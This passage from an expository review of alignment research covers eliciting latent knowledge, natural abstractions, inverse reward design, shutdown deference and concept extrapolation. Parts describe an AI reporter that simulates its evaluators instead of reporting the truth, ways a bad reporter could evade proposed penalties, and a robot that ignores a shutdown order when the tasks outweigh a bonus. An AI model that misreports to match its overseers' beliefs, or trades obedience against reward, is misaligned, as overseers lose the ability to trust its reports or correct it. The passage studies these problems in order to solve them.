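Developers can only train the reporter on questions that people can answer, so they use cases where everyone can see what happened. But another reporter, the *human simulator*, gives exactly the same answers in those cases. It works out what a person would believe after watching the predicted video.

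| What happens | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? | Included in training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, and the camera works | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A theft that the camera shows | No | No | Yes |
| A theft hidden by perfect tampering | No | Yes | No |

Because the translator and the simulator give the same answers on all the training data, training that scores only answers does not favor the translator. Human errors can make it favor the simulator. If people get 5 of 1,000 training answers wrong, the translator disagrees with those 5 labels, while the simulator can match all 1,000.

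Christiano and colleagues consider several possible remedies and look for a way each could fail. One is to have a person operate the vault, try to fool the people watching, and then say what really happened. This defeats a reporter that imitates the people watching, but not one that reasons as well as anyone could using human concepts. Another is to expand those concepts by having people adopt whatever model predicts best. But the best model may not contain anything like "diamond", and then people who adopted it couldn't answer the question either.

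They also consider favouring reporters with certain internal properties. The translator might be simpler than the simulator, for example, because it doesn't have to contain a whole model of human reasoning. But the larger and stranger the predictor's model is, the longer the translation becomes, while the simulator stays the same size. Another idea is to reward reporters whose answers are sensitive to the predictor's internal state, since a translator depends on that state. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes how a bad reporter could get around this by using the state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the stories that fit the video.

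These are worst-case arguments. Christiano and colleagues drop a method as soon as they find one plausible situation in which it fails, and they don't claim that such situations are likely. They considered penalties on computing time more promising than the other remedies. They couldn't say whether matching the two models made up 50 per cent or 5 per cent of the remaining difficulty.

### A proof that answers alone are not enough

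Friedl, Ward and colleagues turned part of this argument into a theorem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (June 2026). They define an honest answer as the one the system considers most probable, given its own model of the world. They assume that an evaluator rewards answers that match the evaluator's best guess, and that training does not favor one system over another that scores equally well. If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, training may produce a system that simulates the evaluator instead of an honest one. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that a system can learn to predict, every fully capable system will simulate the evaluator.

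One of their examples is a system that learns to judge whether computer code is correct. An engineer labels all the training examples accurately. A system that predicts whether code is correct and a system that predicts what the engineer would say both score perfectly on these examples, but they give different answers on code whose faults are too subtle for the engineer to notice.

The theorem is compatible with most systems turning out honest, because it doesn't establish how often training goes wrong. It matters for the translation answer because Friedl and colleagues assume, for convenience, that the system and its developers use the same variables. Training on answers can't guarantee honesty even in this setting, where there is nothing to translate. If the variables differ, it also becomes unclear what honesty would require. Friedl and colleagues ask what an honest answer would be about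 something that corresponds to nothing in the system's model.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a language model with evaluators of varying quality and telling it which kind it is facing. Developers would then ask it to answer as if for an ideal evaluator. This might work, but the training still appears to depend on the model's answers. A model that learned to imitate the best evaluator it met in training would do as well during training as an honest model. The theorem leaves more room for methods that examine the system's internals.

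### Tests on language models

Researchers have tried several ways of finding out what a language model represents as true without relying on human labels for the hard cases. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these methods find truth or some other prominent feature. The researchers gave a model pairs of solutions to mathematics problems, one right and one wrong, and added a remark that some character agreed with one of the two, chosen at random. The remark lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation usually lowered it by less than 5 points, and changing the tense of the text usually lowered it by less than 2. When the task was to identify factually correct political statements, nearly all the methods sorted the statements by political leaning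 instead. One approach they tested, training on easy questions and hoping for honest answers to hard ones, is the first strategy that Christiano and colleagues considered.

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) tests its method on a concept the model doesn't have. The method looks for a set of labels that are consistent with one another and that the model can easily predict from one another. The researchers imagined someone who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, and asked the model only which of two poems was better. The method did no better than guessing. This matters for objectives because a good predictor needs to represent whether the diamond is in the room, but doesn't need to represent one person's taste in poems.

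Other work uses a second language model to translate the first one's internal activity into ordinary sentences. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested whether those sentences express the first model's knowledge or the second's. They taught a model facts about invented people, such as their countries and favourite foods, then asked a translating model that hadn't learned these facts to read them from the first model's activity. When the countries and foods were also invented, both methods they tested got every answer wrong. After they taught the translating model similar facts, its accuracy rose to between 15 and 47 per cent, depending on the question and the method.

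Li and colleagues then reversed the setup so that only the translating model had the facts. A faithful translator would have had nothing to report, but this one answered correctly 12 to 50 per cent of the time. It was drawing on its own knowledge, much as the human simulator answers from what a person would believe. The researchers used models with about 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and they leave open whether larger ones would translate more faithfully. Their result shows that a fluent and correct answer is weak evidence of translation.

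### When feedback is enough to recover the objective

The reporter answers questions of fact, but designers also need to carry over how much each fact matters. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, work out when a system can learn this from human ratings. They assume that the value a person places on an outcome is a weighted sum of its features. The person's rating, however, depends on which features they *believe* are present.

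Suppose a reviewer gives working code 5 points and subtracts 10 for a security flaw. A working program with a hidden flaw is worth −5 to the reviewer, who misses the flaw and rates the program 5. If the reviewer never notices a flaw in any program, the ratings fit a weight of +10 for flaws as well as they fit −10. A system that learns from them could end up with an objective that rewards flaws. If the reviewer does notice the flaw in another working program and rates that program −5, comparing it with a flawless one gives the correct weight of −10. Lang and Forré show that this works even if the reviewer still misses the flaw in the first program, as long as the system knows what the reviewer believed about each program.

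A real system would describe code in its own terms, so Lang and Forré also define a *linear ontology translation*, which calculates each human feature as a weighted sum of the system's features. For instance, if the system counts unchecked inputs and exposed passwords, the reviewer's "security flaws" might be the total of the two, and each would get a weight of −10. They prove that the system can represent the person's values in its own terms if a single translation gives both the features that are really present and those the person believes are present. If the ratings also leave no ambiguity in those terms, the system can recover the person's objective. But a linear translation can fail in simple cases. If an unchecked input is a flaw only when there is also an exposed password, no weighted sum of the two counts gives the right number of flaws.

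This is a stronger result for designers than de Blanc's, because the map has to reproduce human judgements as well as the behaviour of the world. It still starts from a list of features that the person already cares about. Suppose the system discovers that a program reveals a secret through the time it takes to run, which the reviewer didn't know was possible. The system can translate this as a security flaw and subtract 10 points, or leave it out and subtract nothing. Both translations fit every rating the reviewer has given, just as carbon-12 and carbon-14 both fitted the programmers' definition of diamond.

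## The shared-concepts answer: good models of the world will contain the designers' concepts

If the new model contains nothing like "dust" or "diamond", neither de Blanc's search nor training on answers can find a good translation for that concept. Proponents of the shared-concepts answer expect this to be rare, because they think some concepts are so useful for prediction that almost any capable learner will acquire them, and that these include most of the concepts designers use.

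### What an objective has to point to

A latent variable is a quantity that a model infers but doesn't observe directly. Most of what people care about is latent. They infer a tree from the light reaching their eyes, or a friend's happiness from a smile. In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), the alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that this makes human values hard to convey to a machine. The values depend on variables in a person's own model, yet the person cares about the actual things those variables represent, not just a good estimate of them. Someone who pays to have their name engraved on a plaque and launched out of the solar system would mind if the engraver left it off, even though they would never find out.

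Suppose an AI system tries to learn a person's values by showing them pictures of possible worlds and asking for a ranking. The person ranks worlds low if the pictures include news reports of mass graves, but can't penalize killings that no picture shows. The system may conclude that the person wants mass killings kept out of the news. Asking the person to rank actions instead would help only if they could foresee the results, and some actions might not fit their model of the world at all. Genetic engineering, for example, would have made no sense to most premodern people.

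The system could use the person's model of the world or its own. The person's model gives bad predictions wherever the person is wrong, while the system's model may contain nothing that corresponds to "tree" or "happy". Some concepts have no counterpart in any accurate model, as when someone values the happiness of ghosts. The pointers problem is to work out what a person's latent variables correspond to in the world or in another model. De Blanc's maps connected one agent's old and new models, but here one of the models is in a person's head.

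A reviewer of *The Pointers Problem* suggested defining values over a deliberately loose model that many detailed theories could fit. The system could then adopt any theory whose states can be mapped to states of the loose model, and it would score each detailed state by the loose state it maps to. This would let the system change its theory of physics without losing its objective, but, as with de Blanc's maps, anything the loose model left out would still be missing from the objective.

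### Why concepts might converge

Wentworth's reason for optimism is the *natural abstraction hypothesis*, where an abstraction is a summary that leaves out most of the detail. In the AXRP podcast interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, he divides the hypothesis into three claims. The first is that many different kinds of mind, if evolution or training has shaped them in our world, will converge on roughly the same abstractions. The second is that these are mostly the abstractions that people use. The third is that they consist mostly of information that still matters at a distance.

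Wentworth illustrates the part about distance with hard balls on a billiard table that bounce without losing energy. Each collision roughly doubles any error in a prediction of their positions, so an error of a nanometre grows to about a millimetre after 20 collisions. The positions soon become unpredictable, but the total energy stays the same. Wentworth's "telephone theorem" generalizes this to any world where things directly affect only their neighbours. Only information that passes almost perfectly from each step to the next remains relevant far away. A water bottle contains an enormous number of particles, but someone across the room needs only about six numbers for its position and orientation, and a few more for the lid.

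Wentworth also argues from how children learn words. A child can learn "apple" from one or two examples. But there are 2^1,000,000 possible images made of a million black or white dots, and a learner that considered every way of sorting them into apples and other things would need an example of nearly every image. The child must therefore have picked out the likely concepts before hearing the word. This is good evidence that people share a sense of what counts as a thing. It is weaker evidence that machines would share it, because children and their parents also have the same type of brain. Experiments on the concepts of trained neural networks give more direct evidence about machines.

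Good performance doesn't guarantee shared concepts either. Wentworth points out that a system could encrypt its inputs, decrypt its outputs and still behave optimally, while its internal computation looks like pure noise. Wentworth expects training to favour strategies that keep working when the data change a little, and expects those strategies to use natural abstractions, but hasn't proved this.

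### When one model must contain another's concept

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove a more limited result. Two agents, Alice and Bob, each have a model of the same two observable things, X₁ and X₂. Each model explains the connection between them with a latent variable, which Wentworth and Lorell write as Λ. They define two conditions:

- *Mediation*: once you know Λ, X₁ tells you nothing more about X₂, so P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ).
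- *Redundancy*: you can work out Λ from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone.

A latent variable that meets both conditions is a *natural latent*. The temperature of a gas in a closed container nearly meets them. You can measure the temperature from any sizeable portion of the gas, and once you know it, you can learn almost nothing about the motions of the molecules in one portion by studying those in a distant one.

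The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob give the same probabilities to X₁ and X₂, and that both their latent variables satisfy mediation. Alice can then be sure that her variable is a function of Bob's, whatever Bob's is, if and only if hers is a natural latent.

Suppose a box contains equal numbers of two kinds of coin, one that lands heads 70 per cent of the time and one that lands heads 30 per cent of the time. Someone draws a coin and flips it a thousand times. X₁ is the first 500 flips and X₂ is the last 500. Alice's latent variable is the kind of coin. If she knows the kind, the first half of the flips doesn't help her predict the second, so mediation holds. One kind gives about 350 heads in 500 flips and the other about 150, so she can tell the kind from either half, with less than a one in a billion billion chance of a mistake.

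Bob has no concept of a coin's bias. He keeps a running count of heads and uses a rule to make predictions from it. After 500 flips, his count contains everything in the first half that helps predict the second, so it satisfies mediation too. According to the theorem, Bob's count must contain Alice's concept, and here a count above 250 means the coin favours heads.

Bob's variable must already determine the kind of coin. If it didn't, looking at the first half of the flips would reveal the kind and improve his forecast of the second half, but his variable is supposed to make the first half useless for that forecast.

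The guarantee needs redundancy because Bob can choose an awkward latent variable. He could use the first 500 flips themselves, since someone who already knows them learns nothing more about the second half by looking at them again. Alice's concept is then a function of Bob's variable only if the first half alone determines her concept. Bob could also have used the second half, so the second half alone must determine her concept too.

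A concept with only a few noisy signs fails this test. Suppose a room is equally likely to be hot or cold, and Alice's latent variable is which of the two it is. X₁ and X₂ are readings from two thermometers, each with an independent 10 per cent chance of being wrong. Bob can use "the left thermometer reads hot" as his latent variable and predict both readings exactly as well as Alice does, but his variable will differ from the true state of the room one time in ten. With a thousand such thermometers, Alice could split them into two groups of 500, and either group would be enough to determine whether the room is hot or cold. The guarantee therefore depends on how many independent signs a concept has.

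### How much error the theorem tolerates

Few real concepts meet the conditions exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell also prove an approximate version. They measure uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. Let ε₁ be the amount by which Bob's variable fails to make the two observables independent, and let ε₂ be the most uncertainty that either observable alone leaves about Alice's concept. Someone who knows Bob's variable then has at most ε₁ + 2ε₂ bits of uncertainty about Alice's concept.

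In their example, a coin's chance of heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Carol flips it a thousand times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and flips it another thousand times. The second batch nearly always has the same majority as the first unless the coin is close to fair, and on average it leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first majority. Once the coin's bias is known, the batches are exactly independent, so knowing the bias leaves at most 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits, of uncertainty about that majority. For the two thermometers, one reading leaves about 0.47 bits, so the bound is 0.94 bits, which is almost useless because there was only one bit to know.

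Carol's majority is redundant, but it doesn't satisfy mediation, because even if you knew the majority, 900 heads in the first batch would still lead you to expect about 900 in the second. The exact bias satisfies mediation, but you can only estimate it to within about three percentage points from a thousand flips. The approximate bias is therefore the closest thing to a natural latent. Someone who cared about the third decimal place would have no guarantee that another model contained that level of detail.

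A looser definition of natural latents drops the requirement that each observable reveal the latent variable, and requires only that once you know one observable, you learn nothing more about the latent from the other. A commenter on *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* gives the example of a bathroom where the temperature affects both whether the mirror fogs and whether you get goose pimples. If both happen over about the same range of temperatures, then once you've seen the mirror, you learn nothing more about the temperature from your skin, but you still don't know the temperature. The post, from August 2025, set out to prove that whenever a variable approximately meets the looser definition, some variable approximately meets the stricter one. One step was invalid, and a new proof followed in August 2026. In the bathroom, the variable that meets the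 stricter definition is roughly whether the temperature is in the range where the mirror fogs. The guarantee covers this coarse concept, which wouldn't be enough for an owner who wanted the room at exactly 21 degrees.

### A better predictor may not need the concept

Alice and Bob have to agree only about X₁ and X₂. Even this is a substantial assumption for a system that learns new features, since such features often let it predict things its designers can't. Suppose Bob learns to tell from the movement of the flipper's thumb how each coin will land. His probabilities for the flips then differ from Alice's, so the theorem no longer applies to the flips, and he may no longer need the coin's bias. Alice would have to look for other observations on which they still agree.

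They also have to divide the world into the same two parts. Two thermometers in one room share information about its temperature. But someone could describe the same readings by their average and their difference. If the thermometers' errors are equally large and normally distributed, the average and the difference are independent, so there is no connection for a latent variable to explain. The usual reply is that physics gives a reason to divide the world by place, because things mostly affect what is near them. That seems right for thermometers, but physicists also find it useful to describe a cloud of particles by its centre of mass, which depends on all of them at once.

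### Different purposes, different summaries

The theorem does not include Alice's and Bob's goals. If their memory is limited, differences in their goals or in how much they can store can lead them to keep different information. Suppose a cleaning robot can store one label for each room. There are three kinds of floor and four kinds of dirt, and every combination is equally likely. The robot earns 4 points for matching its brush to the floor or 5 for matching its soap to the dirt, but it can try only one of these in each room, and a mismatch earns nothing.

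| Labels available | Average if the label records the floor | Average if the label records the dirt |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 4 | 3.75 |
| Four | 4 | 5 |

With three labels, the robot should record the kind of floor, because it could match only three of the four kinds of dirt. With four labels, it should record the kind of dirt instead. The extra memory replaces the old concept with an unrelated one, so an objective that referred to the kind of floor would no longer refer to anything the robot records.

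The statistician David Blackwell proved that one summary is at least as good as another for every possible purpose only if you can produce the second from the first, perhaps by adding noise. You can't work out either the dirt or the floor from the other, so each summary is better for some purposes. Agents with arbitrary aims therefore have no reason to converge on the same summary. Wentworth would reply that real aims aren't arbitrary. As Wentworth told AXRP, most interesting agents want to affect things far away, and they can use only the information that survives over a distance.

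Sam Eisenstat's theory of *condensation* reaches a more hopeful result by having agents prepare for many questions at once. Demski's *Condensation* (2025) explains it with an information desk where clerks keep notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps to answer. When a visitor asks several questions together, a clerk fetches every notebook with a matching tag. The clerks aim to fetch as little text as possible in total. Putting material shared by fluid mechanics and population dynamics, such as differential equations, in a separate notebook with both tags helps them do this. If the questions were about flips of one coin, the shared notebook would contain the coin's bias.

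Eisenstat proved that any two nearly perfect ways of organizing the same material must approximately correspond. In the best case, how often visitors ask each question doesn't matter, so agents with different priorities can end up with the same notebooks. But the agents need the same list of questions, and a robot's list may not include whether the owner was fond of the vase. Demski adds that nearly perfect organization isn't always possible and that the theory ignores the computation needed to get an answer from the notebooks.

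### Values that leave few traces

The standard examples in this research are gases, dogs, trees and biased coins. *A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026) objects that "friendship", "loyalty" and "goodness" hardly ever appear, though discussions of alignment are often about such values. It proposes working through a more varied list, from balls and oranges to monogamy and consciousness.

Commenters there doubted even some ordinary concepts. Stools, office chairs and airplane seats may have little in common except that one person can sit on them. One commenter suggested that honesty may apply only between agents that communicate as near equals. Someone who sets an ant trap deceives the ants, but few people would call this dishonest. The commenter worried that a superintelligent system might see its dealings with people the same way.

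Part of the answer to this objection is that people build chairs in huge numbers and write constantly about friendship and honesty, so a system that predicts what people do and say would benefit from learning these concepts. A concept also doesn't have to be a natural latent for different minds to share it. *Natural Abstractions*, a critique of Wentworth's research, separates the hypothesis that many minds learn similar abstractions from the hypothesis that redundant information explains which ones they learn. Wentworth considers algebraic concepts such as groups and fields clearly natural, but concedes that the current mathematics can't handle them.

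The objection is stronger for particular things. Suppose the owner's vase was a gift from a friend who has since died, and the robot breaks it and replaces it with an identical one. The two vases look the same to any camera. The difference the owner cares about may be recorded only in the owner's memory, or nowhere if nobody mentions the replacement. The concept of the original vase therefore has almost no redundancy.

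### The same concept with a different edge

Two agents can share a concept and still disagree about borderline cases. People once counted whales as fish, and biologists now classify them as mammals. Wentworth doesn't think the earlier view was confused. In Wentworth's account, words refer to clusters of similar things, and a whale's shape puts it near the edge of the fish cluster. Its metabolism and genes put it among the mammals, and that classification is more useful for most of what biologists study. People can agree on what a typical fish is like even if the cluster has no sharp boundary.

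People can talk about fish without agreeing on exactly what counts as one, but an objective may need that boundary. If designers tell a system to maximize the number of fish in a bay, it has to know whether whales count. The designers may never have considered this, and learning about genes could change the system's answer without any change in the objective. A system that searches for high scores is also more likely than a person to reach cases near a concept's boundary. A cleaning robot might agree with its owner about every ordinary clean floor, then discover that its own concept of clean also includes a floor with the dust sealed under varnish. Designers could reduce this risk by giving full credit only for typical cases, though the robot would then lose credit for good but unusual results.

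### Having a concept and pursuing it

A robot can model vases perfectly even if its score depends only on dust. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* draws this distinction between modeling something and having it as a goal for human values in general. A system that pursues human values has to connect its own goals to the concepts rather than merely track "quoted human concepts". Christiano and colleagues' human simulator represents "diamond" only in this quoted form, as something people have beliefs about.

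In *The Plan* (2025), Wentworth proposes to make the connection by looking through an AI system's internal concepts for a good target and then redirecting the system's search towards it. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that the theorem shows only that a translation exists in principle, and that agents still have to work out which words go with which latent variables. If natural abstraction failed completely, there might be no suitable concept to find. *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* considers a case where a faithful translation of a human concept would be too long to fit inside the system, and concludes that full alignment with human values would then be unachievable.

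Even when a system has the relevant concepts, somebody has to choose among them. A capable cleaning robot could have one concept for vases, another for what its owner calls a vase, and a third for things its owner would be upset to lose. In an ordinary office, all three might refer to the same object.

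## The open-objective answer: keep the objective uncertain and ask when new features appear

On the open-objective answer, a robot treats its stated score as evidence of what people want and stays unsure about anything that evidence doesn't settle, including which of its concepts its owner cares about. When a feature it is unsure about starts to affect its choices, the robot plans cautiously or asks.

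### Reading a reward as a clue

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the best-known version. An engineer, Alice, programs a robot, Rob, to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass where possible. She expects only grass and dirt paths, so her reward function covers nothing else. When Rob comes to a stretch of lava, it will drive straight through if it takes the reward literally, because the reward has no penalty for lava.

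Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think Rob should consider where Alice expected it to work. A reward that penalized lava would have produced exactly the same behaviour in those places, since they had no lava to avoid. Her leaving it out is therefore no evidence that she doesn't mind it. The robot can express this by giving each candidate for the true objective, w, a probability:

P(w | stated reward) ∝ P(w) · exp(β · V(w)) / Z(w).

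P(w) is the candidate's prior probability, before the robot takes the stated reward into account. V(w) is the value that w assigns to the behaviour the stated reward produces in the training environment. The number β measures how good the robot thinks the designer is at writing rewards. Z(w) adds up the same exponential for every reward the designer could have written, so a candidate doesn't become more probable just because it assigns a high value to all behaviour.

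Suppose the cleaning robot's designers had only rooms without vases in mind, and their score makes it remove 10 units of dust in 10 minutes. One candidate for the true objective is the score itself, a second also subtracts 10 for a broken vase, and a third subtracts a point for each unit of dust removed instead of adding one. The behaviour is worth 9 on the first two and −11 on the third, so the third becomes very improbable. The first two keep their original odds relative to each other, because nothing the robot could do in those rooms would break a vase. The score also carries no information about anything else that never varied in training, such as a lamp that was in every room and that the robot couldn't affect.

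Calculating Z(w) exactly requires solving a planning problem for every reward the designer might have written. As a shortcut, the robot can work out how it would behave under the stated reward, then treat that behaviour as β expert demonstrations.

### Planning for the worst candidate

Having several candidate objectives doesn't by itself make a robot careful. Suppose the fast clean is certain to break a vase, and the robot thinks a broken vase is equally likely to be worth −10, 0 or +10 to the owner. The fast clean is then worth −1, 9 or 19, for an average of 9, so the robot prefers it to the slow clean, which is worth 7. The robot would make the same choice under the original score, because the average weight on vases is zero. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that, in general, maximizing expected reward is the same as planning with the average candidate, which ignores the uncertainty.

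They therefore have the robot choose the plan with the best worst case. The fast clean could be worth as little as −1 and the slow one is worth 7, so the robot cleans slowly. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes the aim as choosing actions whose reward varies little across candidates.

With this kind of caution, however, the same candidates can lead to opposite plans depending on the reference point. If the robot measures the fast clean by how much it improves on the slow one, the result is −8, 2 or 12, and the worst case of −8 rules out the fast clean. If it measures the slow clean by how much it improves on the fast one, the result is 8, −2 or −12, and the worst case of −12 rules out the slow clean. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried several reference points and got the best results by comparing each plan with what the robot would typically have experienced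 in training. They thought this worked because their test maps resembled the training maps, and they expected the right reference point to depend on the situation.

### The lava tests

The 2017 experiments used a small grid world. The training maps were 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, and the test maps were 5 per cent lava. In the simplest version, Rob had a feature for lava that Alice's reward had never needed. In another, two sets of sensor readings had always matched in training, but on lava one set indicated grass and the other indicated the target. Rob's best choice was to head for a target that both sets indicated.

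The harder versions had no lava feature. Rob received 50 numbers for each square that depended noisily on its terrain. Alice's reward was either a formula fitted to 1,000 examples of dirt, grass and target, or a score based on a classifier that sorted each square into one of those three types.

The cautious robot avoided lava much better than one that optimized the reward as written. With the fitted formula, it did about as well as it had with a ready-made lava feature. The classifier made the task much harder for every method, because it was fairly likely to label at least one lava square as a target. This label discarded the evidence that the square was unusual before the robot planned its route. An uncertain objective is thus of little use if an earlier stage of the system has put new things into old categories.

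Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot also avoids good surprises, such as "a giant pot of gold". A cleaning robot built this way would leave a lost wedding ring under the sofa, because picking it up might be bad. The researchers expected progress to come from having the robot ask its designer follow-up questions.

### When asking is worth it

Suppose the cleaning robot has ruled out that its owner likes broken vases, and now thinks the owner is equally likely to mind them or not. The fast clean is worth 9 if the owner doesn't mind and −1 if the owner does, for an average of 4. Without asking, the robot does best to choose the slow clean, which is worth 7. If it asks, it can do the fast clean when the owner doesn't mind and the slow one otherwise, for an average of (9 + 7) / 2 = 8. A question is therefore worth up to 1 point of the owner's time.

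*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* proves a general version of this. A robot that aims to maximize a person's utility can carry out a plan, do nothing, or defer to the person, who then allows the plan or switches the robot off. If the person never makes mistakes and the robot is unsure what they want, deferring is always optimal. The proof uses the same inequality as London and Mohseni's theorem on the value of refinement, but here the person makes the choice, so the person gains from it.

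But if the owner answers wrongly with probability e, asking is worth 8 − 5e, which is better than 7 only when e is below 0.2. If the robot is already certain that the owner minds, asking is worth 7 − 8e, which is less than 7 for any chance of error. The paper proves that deferring to a person who makes mistakes is never the best choice for a robot with no uncertainty. In 1,000 simulations, each with 30 noisy preferences to learn from, a robot that kept only its single best estimate of the person's utility never deferred, while robots that used even rough approximations of their uncertainty often did.

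This gives designers a practical reason to keep an objective open even if their best guess is good. A robot that settles on a value for vases as soon as it learns to recognize them has no reason to listen when people correct that value.

### People who can't rank the options

The December 2025 argument also covers cases where a person has no ranking to report. Suppose vacuuming scores 9 for cleanliness and 3 for quiet, and sweeping scores 5 and 8. An owner who gives cleanliness and quiet weights of 0.5 each prefers sweeping, by 6.5 to 6. If the weights are 0.6 and 0.4, the owner prefers vacuuming, by 6.6 to 6.2. An owner who has no fixed weights but must choose anyway may answer differently from day to day.

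A robot that assumes a single utility function sees these reversals as mistakes. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* proves that a perfectly rational person appears error-prone when forced to choose between options they can't compare, and a robot that is certain of its estimate then has no reason to defer to them. Developers commonly train language models on such forced choices between two answers. The paper calls this procedure "flawed from the start" and recommends letting people reply that they can't compare the two. The robot would then learn several utility functions and prefer one option to another only if it is better on the relevant functions together.

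New features seem especially likely to produce such cases, since people have had no practice at weighing them. But the remedy can leave the robot unable to act. If neither vacuuming nor sweeping is better on both counts, the robot can't rank them, and it doesn't clean the floor until someone chooses.

The paper also argues that some instructions should take strict priority over everything else. Suppose designers give a robot a bonus of 100 for obeying an order to shut down, and each task it completes is worth 9. If ignoring the order lets the robot complete twelve more tasks, it gains 108 and loses only 100. A larger bonus only raises the number of tasks needed to outweigh it. The paper proposes ranking options by obedience first and using tasks only to break ties. This kind of ranking is called "non-Archimedean", meaning that no number of completed tasks can make up for disobedience. It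 would also prevent any source of value that a learning system discovers later from outweighing the order, provided the system still understands what counts as shutting down.

### When old features come apart

Inverse reward design starts with a set of candidate objectives. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at the company Aligned AI, focuses on how a system could produce candidates when its concepts stop working, a breakdown he calls *model splintering*. The repair is called *concept extrapolation*. In *Concept Extrapolation*, Franklin, Gorman and colleagues (2023) define it as taking a concept, feature or goal from one context and extending it safely to a more general one.

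A car painted a new colour is still a car, but some concepts can be extended to new cases in more than one reasonable way. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, Armstrong gives the example of temperature. People once had a single idea that covered "it feels hot today". That idea later developed into both the physicist's definition in terms of energy and entropy and the account of how nerves and brains produce the feeling of heat. An objective such as "keep the room warm" might have to be based on one or the other.

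In this method, the system first detects that features that used to occur together no longer do. It then generates several versions of the objective that fit all the old cases but differ on the new ones. Finally, it chooses cautiously among them or asks which one is intended. Armstrong's toy example is a system that learns from pictures of smiling people with the word "happy" written on them and unsmiling people with the word "sad". When the system becomes able to change the writing, it should infer that its reward could have been based on either the faces or the words.

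New observations help to determine which interpretations of the objective are worth considering. Suppose every training picture shows two identical digits, one above the other, either two zeros or two ones. People see two features, the upper digit and the lower digit, but a system could classify the pictures just as well by the left-hand curve of the upper zero, or by any of hundreds of other details. If it then sees unlabelled pictures with a zero above a one, it should distinguish the upper digit from the lower one. If the new pictures instead join the left half of a zero to the right half of a one, it should distinguish the left half from the right. The system can therefore wait to see which features vary separately before it tries to determine what its objective meant.

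To choose cautiously, Armstrong suggests giving each candidate objective diminishing returns, for example by adding the logarithms of a plan's scores. Suppose one plan scores 12 on the first candidate and 1 on the second, while another scores 5 on both. Adding the scores favours the first plan by 13 to 10. Adding their logarithms ranks plans in the same order as multiplying the scores, which favours the second plan by 25 to 12. This discourages plans that do badly on any one candidate, but it works only if the candidates are not direct opposites.

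### The CoinRun test

CoinRun is a platform game in which a character gets past monsters and lava to collect a coin. In the training levels of the standard test, the coin is always at the far right. An agent therefore gets the same reward whether it learns to fetch the coin or to run to the right, and agents tend to learn to run to the right. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) found that this became less likely when the coin was placed randomly more often during training. Varying the coin's position helps designers who already suspect that the coin might not always be at the far right.

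In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tried to correct the goal without any reward from the new levels. They first trained a standard agent on 100,000 levels with the coin at the right. Their own agent also started from the usual levels, then explored 50 levels with the coin in random places, saving images from the first 50 time steps of each. An algorithm compared these images with those from the usual levels and produced two candidate rewards, one for reaching the right-hand side and one for getting the coin.

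A "prudent" version of the agent maximized the average of the two. Another version showed a person two images, one that scored highly on each candidate, and the person picked the one with the coin. This version then trained for 100,000 time steps on the chosen candidate. The researchers tested the agents on 50,000 new levels:

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Moves right, with random jumps | 55.50% |
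| Standard training | 59.13% |
| Prudent, with no human answer | 65.42% |
| One human answer | 71.70% |

Since the coin is often on the way, even an agent that ignores it will collect it more than half the time. The standard agent's lead of 3.63 points over random jumping may come entirely from dodging monsters. In one level, the standard agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin behind it, while the agent given the human answer went back for the coin.

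A single answer therefore added about 6 points to what prudence alone achieved. The result is encouraging for the general approach but hard to build on, since the algorithm is proprietary. Armstrong and colleagues also don't report how often an agent would succeed if it had trained with the true reward on randomly placed coins, so it is unclear how many of the remaining failures come from the wrong goal rather than poor play. And the agent explored to learn which features might occur separately, which is harmless in a video game but could break several of an owner's vases.

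### Teaching a robot the missing feature

Sometimes the person notices a distinction that the robot lacks. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot arm that carries a cup of coffee over a laptop. The robot's objective has no feature for distance to the laptop, so a worried person pushes the arm aside.

The robot estimates how well its existing features can explain the push. If they explain it badly, the robot asks for *feature traces*. To give one, the person places the arm above the laptop, where the missing feature is strongest, then moves it outwards until the distance feels safe. The robot assumes that the feature gets weaker at each step. The average trace in the experiments had 39 recorded positions, which gives 741 comparisons between pairs of positions, and a neural network learns the feature from these comparisons. The robot then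 adds the feature to its objective with a weight of zero and adjusts the weight to fit the push that it couldn't explain.

Bobu and colleagues compared this with a method that learns the whole objective from demonstrations of the task. On three tasks, each with one missing feature, they checked the learned objectives against the true ones at 10,000 arm positions. The objectives learned from traces were closer at every amount of data they tried, even though the demonstrations contained more recorded positions. They then asked 12 people to teach three features in a simulator, using 10 traces per feature. The resulting features were much closer in quality to those taught by an expert than to those of an untrained network. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) extends the method so that a person can teach every feature separately before the robot learns how to combine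 them.

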